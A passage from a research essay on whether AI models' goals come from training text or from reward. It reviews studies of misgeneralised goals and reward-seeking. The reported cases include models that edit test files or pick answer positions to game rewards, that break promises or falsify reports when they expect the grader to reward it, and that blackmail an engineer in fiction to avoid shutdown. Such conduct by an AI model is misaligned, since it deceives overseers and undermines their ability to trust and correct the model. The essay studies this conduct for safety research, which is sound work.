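After training on a red cross alone, the agent values a black cross at 4 and a red ring at 1, and the model predicts that it will choose the cross about 95% of the time. When training on the black cross begins, the object is already worth 4, so only 1 more is left to divide between its shape and color, and black gets just 0.2. The agent still values red. The full model, which also lets training on one feature affect others, predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that individual agents could easily have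 turned out differently.

The chance that a learner will act on a goal before training can also matter. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only the weight of each. They prove that policies which earn less than the maximum die out, and that among those which earn the maximum, the one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead. In their model, the logit of a policy with weight w and reward r changes at the rate

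w × (r − average reward)

Suppose an untrained agent goes right 30% of the time, goes for the coin 10% of the time and wanders the rest of the time. The first two policies earn 1 and wandering earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The logit for going right rises at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while the logit for going for the coin rises at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. By the time wandering has fallen to 5%, the agent goes right about 87% of the time and goes for the coin about 8%. Going for the coin has become less likely, even though it always earned full reward, because the agent tried it less often than going right. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so this calculation shows how a small initial preference can grow, but not how far it will.

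### Results from language models

To demonstrate such selection, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. When the researchers rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The researchers had built in both characters, so the experiment doesn't show how often training creates such a choice on its own.

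Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained language models with reward on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right, down from 82%, and chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. Another model judged that a biased version of Qwen2.5-3B did this on about two-thirds of the test questions.

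The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. A small difference in reward probably explains the results better than the idea that training reinforced what the models were already inclined to do, because Llama 3.1-8B could solve most of the problems too. Always choosing A earned slightly more reward than solving the problems, since it never produced a wrong answer. The first stage of training also asked for a letter without any reasoning, which would have favored the shortcut further. The largest Qwen2.5 model tested had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models take the shortcut.

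The shortcut also appeared in subjects outside mathematics, and further training did not always remove it. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions from a general knowledge test. Brown and Young saw similar persistence in mazes.

The documents a language model has read can also affect which goal it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then trained both on identical conversations that expressed preferences for certain cheeses. According to a post on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one model's documents based those preferences on affordability and the other's on pro-American values, and each model generalised in line with its documents. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found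 that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that the model already had leanings before the fine-tuning.

### Whether these are goals

Shah and colleagues' definition covers ascribed goals, and some of the cases fit even that loose sense better than others. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences over unfamiliar objects. Saying that such an agent wants crosses helps an observer predict its behavior, which is Dennett's test for ascribing a goal, even if the cause is a simple attraction to certain shapes.

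By contrast, the word "goal" adds little for the models that learned to choose A. Mishra and colleagues gave a biased version of Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model had learned to choose a position and wasn't trying to bring about any outcome. Gopher's needless question may likewise only imitate the examples in its prompt.

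CoinRun falls somewhere in between. The agent got past obstacles on levels it had never seen, which takes more than holding down one key. Yet Armstrong and colleagues show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. For such cases, Langosco and colleagues have a formal test of whether a path is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. The test worked on paths they had constructed in a grid world, but it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

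When the surroundings change, a fixed response may stop working, whereas an agent that steers towards an outcome can find a new way to reach it. One could test the CoinRun agent on levels where it has to go left for a while to get further right. If it took the detour, it would have something closer to a goal of getting to the right. If it pushed against the obstacle, it might have only a habit of moving right, or it might have the goal but be unable to plan the route.

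## Do a language model's goals come from text or from reward?

The CoinRun agent must have learned to run to the right from training with reward, because it had no other training. A language model learns from a vast amount of text before it receives any reward, including text about exams, employers, robots and AI training. If the finished model breaks a promise in order to pass a test, it might be playing an AI character from a story, or training with reward might have given it a drive to pass tests.

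Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying one cause and keeping the other fixed. In their simplest forms, the two accounts lead to different predictions:

| What researchers vary | If goals come from text | If goals come from reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of AI in pre-training | Finished models have different goals | Differences fade as training with reward continues |
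| What post-training rewards | Models still take their goals from characters in the text | Goals follow whatever earned reward |
| Length of training with reward | Goals change little once training has fixed the Assistant's character | Rewarded goals keep getting stronger |

Text can also affect behaviour without supplying a goal. A student who reads that an examiner likes long answers will write longer ones, but only if she already wants a good mark. Similarly, a model could learn from text what graders like, while its motive for pleasing them comes from reward.

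### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The CoinRun agent earned plenty of reward without a concept of a grader, so it wouldn't count as reward-seeking.

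Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable, because capable models may suspect a test. One model called the stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treat a claim about the grader as true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it. If they did, the model might copy that AI, as models in the *Story Imprinting* experiments picked up preferences from helpers in stories.

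Even then, one new belief is not enough to identify a model's goal. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code, and starts using them. Its goal may be reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It began to use them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

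To remove this ambiguity, the researchers train two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

grader gap = rate(grader for, developer against) − rate(grader against, developer for)

If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap.

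A rate that starts at 98% can rise by at most two percentage points, however strongly the grader influences the model. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. A rise from 98% to 99% is then a change of 0.70, which is larger than the 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

### What happened during training with reward

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run in which OpenAI trained o3 with reward to improve its capabilities, without safety training. For each of three matters of coding style, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and also set the last three against one another. They further trained two copies of each checkpoint for each combination, which produced 36 models per checkpoint.

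The grader's advantage, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. If o3 had only got better at absorbing documents or obeying authorities, those gaps should have grown too. All four checkpoints came from the same run, so the reward training in that run probably caused the increase. However, the increase was clear in only two of the four sets of tasks that the researchers used throughout, and the other two gave mixed results.

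They then tried something more serious than coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. The documents set completing tasks against honesty. The early and late checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
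| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so nearly all of its gap comes from breaking the promise less often when it believed that honesty earned reward. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects the grader to reward honesty, then lie when it expects a different grader. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators.

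In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader will probably run tests on the code, makes the promise, and uses the tool anyway. This reasoning suggests what the model's motives are, but the comparison between copies is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model describing those motives accurately.

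The researchers also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

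Redwood Research provided an independent check. It had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b with reward on coding tasks, and this version learned to pass them by editing the test files. Its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less deeply. The documents never mention editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

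These results fit the prediction that rewarded goals get stronger with more training. However, they come from short coding tasks, and the evidence about how the gap grows during a run comes from one run of one model family. Safety training might have reduced the gap. The further training on documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

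### Whether these models want reward

The grader gap does not show why a model cares about its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both. Researchers might be able to separate these motives by teaching a model that a grader still scores its work but that nobody uses the scores. A model that wants approval for its own sake would keep pleasing the grader, while one that wants to avoid modification would have no reason to.

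Turner argued in December 2025 that reward hacking, as people usually use the term, does not show that models have reward as a goal. The term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model might try to raise the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the program that computes it, or it might satisfy a task's tests in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is of the second kind, which his 2022 argument did not address.

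Turner cites an experiment, published in 2024, in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude, step by step, towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner also doubts that written reasoning can settle the matter. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, may be repeating the way people write about AI, or may want the reward for some further purpose.

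The 2026 results answer part of this. From documents the researchers had made up, the models learned which coding style the grader supposedly liked, and something in the models made them act on this new belief about reward. Old habits alone can't explain that, and the results don't depend on how a model describes its reasons.

But in the main tests, the model never had to choose between reward and finishing the task. Breaking the promise both completes the task and pleases the grader, and code works equally well with comprehensions or loops. A model whose goal is to finish its tasks, and which treats the grader as the judge of what counts as finished, would behave in much the same way as one whose goal is reward.

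Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example that comes closer to a real conflict. A user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. The model gave up the user's task for the reward, but this is a single transcript, and the model did nothing to the reward signal. On some tests, o3 checkpoints also opened the grading script in up to a third of runs, though looking at how a grader works is different from altering its scores.

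Turner has said he would be proved wrong if a model given only ordinary training with reward met two conditions. It would have to prefer reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks, and it would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. None of the o3 results meets that standard, so they don't refute his narrow claim. His 2022 forecast that reward would be at most a minor goal seems less accurate, because the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

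He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will come to want reward. One of his reasons is that pre-training text often portrays clever AIs as trying to get reward. A model that sees itself as a clever AI might do the same, so its desire for reward could come from text.

### Changing the descriptions of AI in the text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether descriptions of AI in training text shape how models behave. They trained language models from scratch and changed only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

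The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not the others. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
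| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models bad is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could be mostly a move towards guessing. The rise also disappeared in the other situations. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as text about hostile robots, so it isn't clear which removal helped.

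All four models then went through the same post-training, which used example conversations and pairs of better and worse replies. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time in the situations the documents covered, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from documents about well-behaved AIs. So some of pre-training's influence survived, as the text account predicts.

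After post-training, the model that had learned from documents about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. If so, a model does more with text than imitate the characters it finds there most often. Documents about well-behaved AIs were nearly as effective when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the base model's training as when they included them throughout. After post-training, the first approach led to bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the second.

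These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. They were also tested on choices between two written options, which are more direct evidence of what a model predicts an AI assistant would do than of what the model itself would work to bring about. Most importantly, their post-training did not include long training with reward on tasks with checkable answers, which is what widened the grader gap in o3. The experiment therefore can't show whether good influences from text would last through such training. In a separate test, documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

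### Reasons, principles and stories

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers favour the explanation that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. They also considered whether reward had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, or whether training on other tasks had generalised badly.

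Some of their evidence fits this well. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about AIs that act on good principles also reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers add that later training with reward made their models behave better. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't rule out that rewards for coding and similar tasks had caused some of the misconduct.

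The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The persona account offers a plausible explanation. A refusal without a reason could come from a principled character, a timid one, or one that didn't notice the opportunity, but a stated reason makes the principled character much more likely. The examples with reasons may also have contained better advice for new cases. Either way, all these examples ended in the right action, so training on the right action did not by itself determine how the model would generalise.

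Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, worked even more efficiently. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model also did better in a broader audit of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

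The researchers also used documents about the constitution and fictional stories, many about an AI that handles difficult conversations calmly and sets sensible boundaries. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through training that rewarded harmless behaviour. This is a fairly easy test of whether text has lasting effects, since the documents and the rewards favoured the same conduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating.

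Reward can have broad good effects too. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and it improved on several tests of alignment, according to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026). Samyani and Jozdien got similar results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but much weaker ones with other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. The improvements are hard to interpret on their own, because a model that had learned to please graders would also tend to do well on such tests.

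### When cheating spreads

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved more widely. Text and reward seem to have worked together in this case. Reward explains the cheating, which earned points, but it does not directly explain why the model also talked of world domination, since that earned nothing.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task properly. This could lead to other misconduct that pleases a grader, but it doesn't explain why a model would talk about world domination, which seldom pleases one. The persona account explains such talk because it predicts that a model that learns to cheat will also take on other traits of a cheater.

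Inoculation prompting supports this explanation because it prevented the wider misconduct even though cheating still earned reward. If reward had produced that misconduct independently of what the model had learned about people, the instruction should have mattered much less, unless it worked only by reducing how much training changed the model. In this case, reward probably determined which behaviour grew stronger, and associations learned from text affected which other behaviours appeared with it.

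If the Assistant were a single character that held all of a model's goals, improving that character should improve the model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings seem to conflict with the broad improvements from ethical advice and stories, but both can be true if some training changes the character while much of it only teaches responses to familiar situations. Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on examples close to the blackmail tests, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models did.

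Poor generalisation fits best with a model that has many partly separate dispositions, some from text and some from reward. It fits the reward account no better than the text account, because a general wish to please graders should also show up in many contexts. It is also becoming harder to tell which disposition caused a particular action. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so we will learn less about its motives from the reasoning it does write.

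### An experiment that varies both

The studies of text either kept post-training the same or used rewards that agreed with the text. The o3 study followed one model through training with reward but didn't vary its pre-training text. To compare the two causes, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. They could pre-train one model on ordinary text and another on text with discussion of AI, graders and rewards removed. They would then train one copy of each model with tests that only honest work can pass and another copy with faulty tests that reward cheating, and measure the grader gap in all four.

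Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gaps came out like this:

| Pre-training text | Sound tests | Faulty tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI discussion removed | 5 points | 45 points |
| Ordinary text | 10 points | 80 points |

On average, faulty tests would raise the gap by 55 points and ordinary text would raise it by 20, so reward would be the larger cause. But faulty tests would add 70 points after ordinary text and only 40 without the discussion of AI:

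(80 − 10) − (45 − 5) = 30

That difference would show that text about AI makes a model more prone to learn reward-seeking from faulty tests. If removing the text left the effect of faulty tests unchanged, the stereotype of the reward-hungry AI would contribute little to reward-seeking. If removing it eliminated the effect, reward would produce a reward-seeker only when the model had also learned from that text. Turner has proposed a similar check. If someone trains a model that pursues the reward signal, he wants to know whether the same training has that result in a model that has never learned from text about AI.

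Researchers would need to adapt the grader gap, because the documents used to measure it would expose the filtered models to text about graders. They could add tests that offer a reward without describing a grader, including choices between getting a reward and finishing a task. They should also repeat the measurements during training, since a difference due to text might be large at first and then fade. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so a small version of the experiment is already possible, though models of that size may be too weak for the more realistic tasks.

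Even the full experiment would test only the influence of text about AI and its training. People also write about students who cram for exams and employees who work only to impress the boss. A model could learn from this writing what it is to work for a grade or for approval, and nobody could remove all of it from the training text and still have a useful language model.
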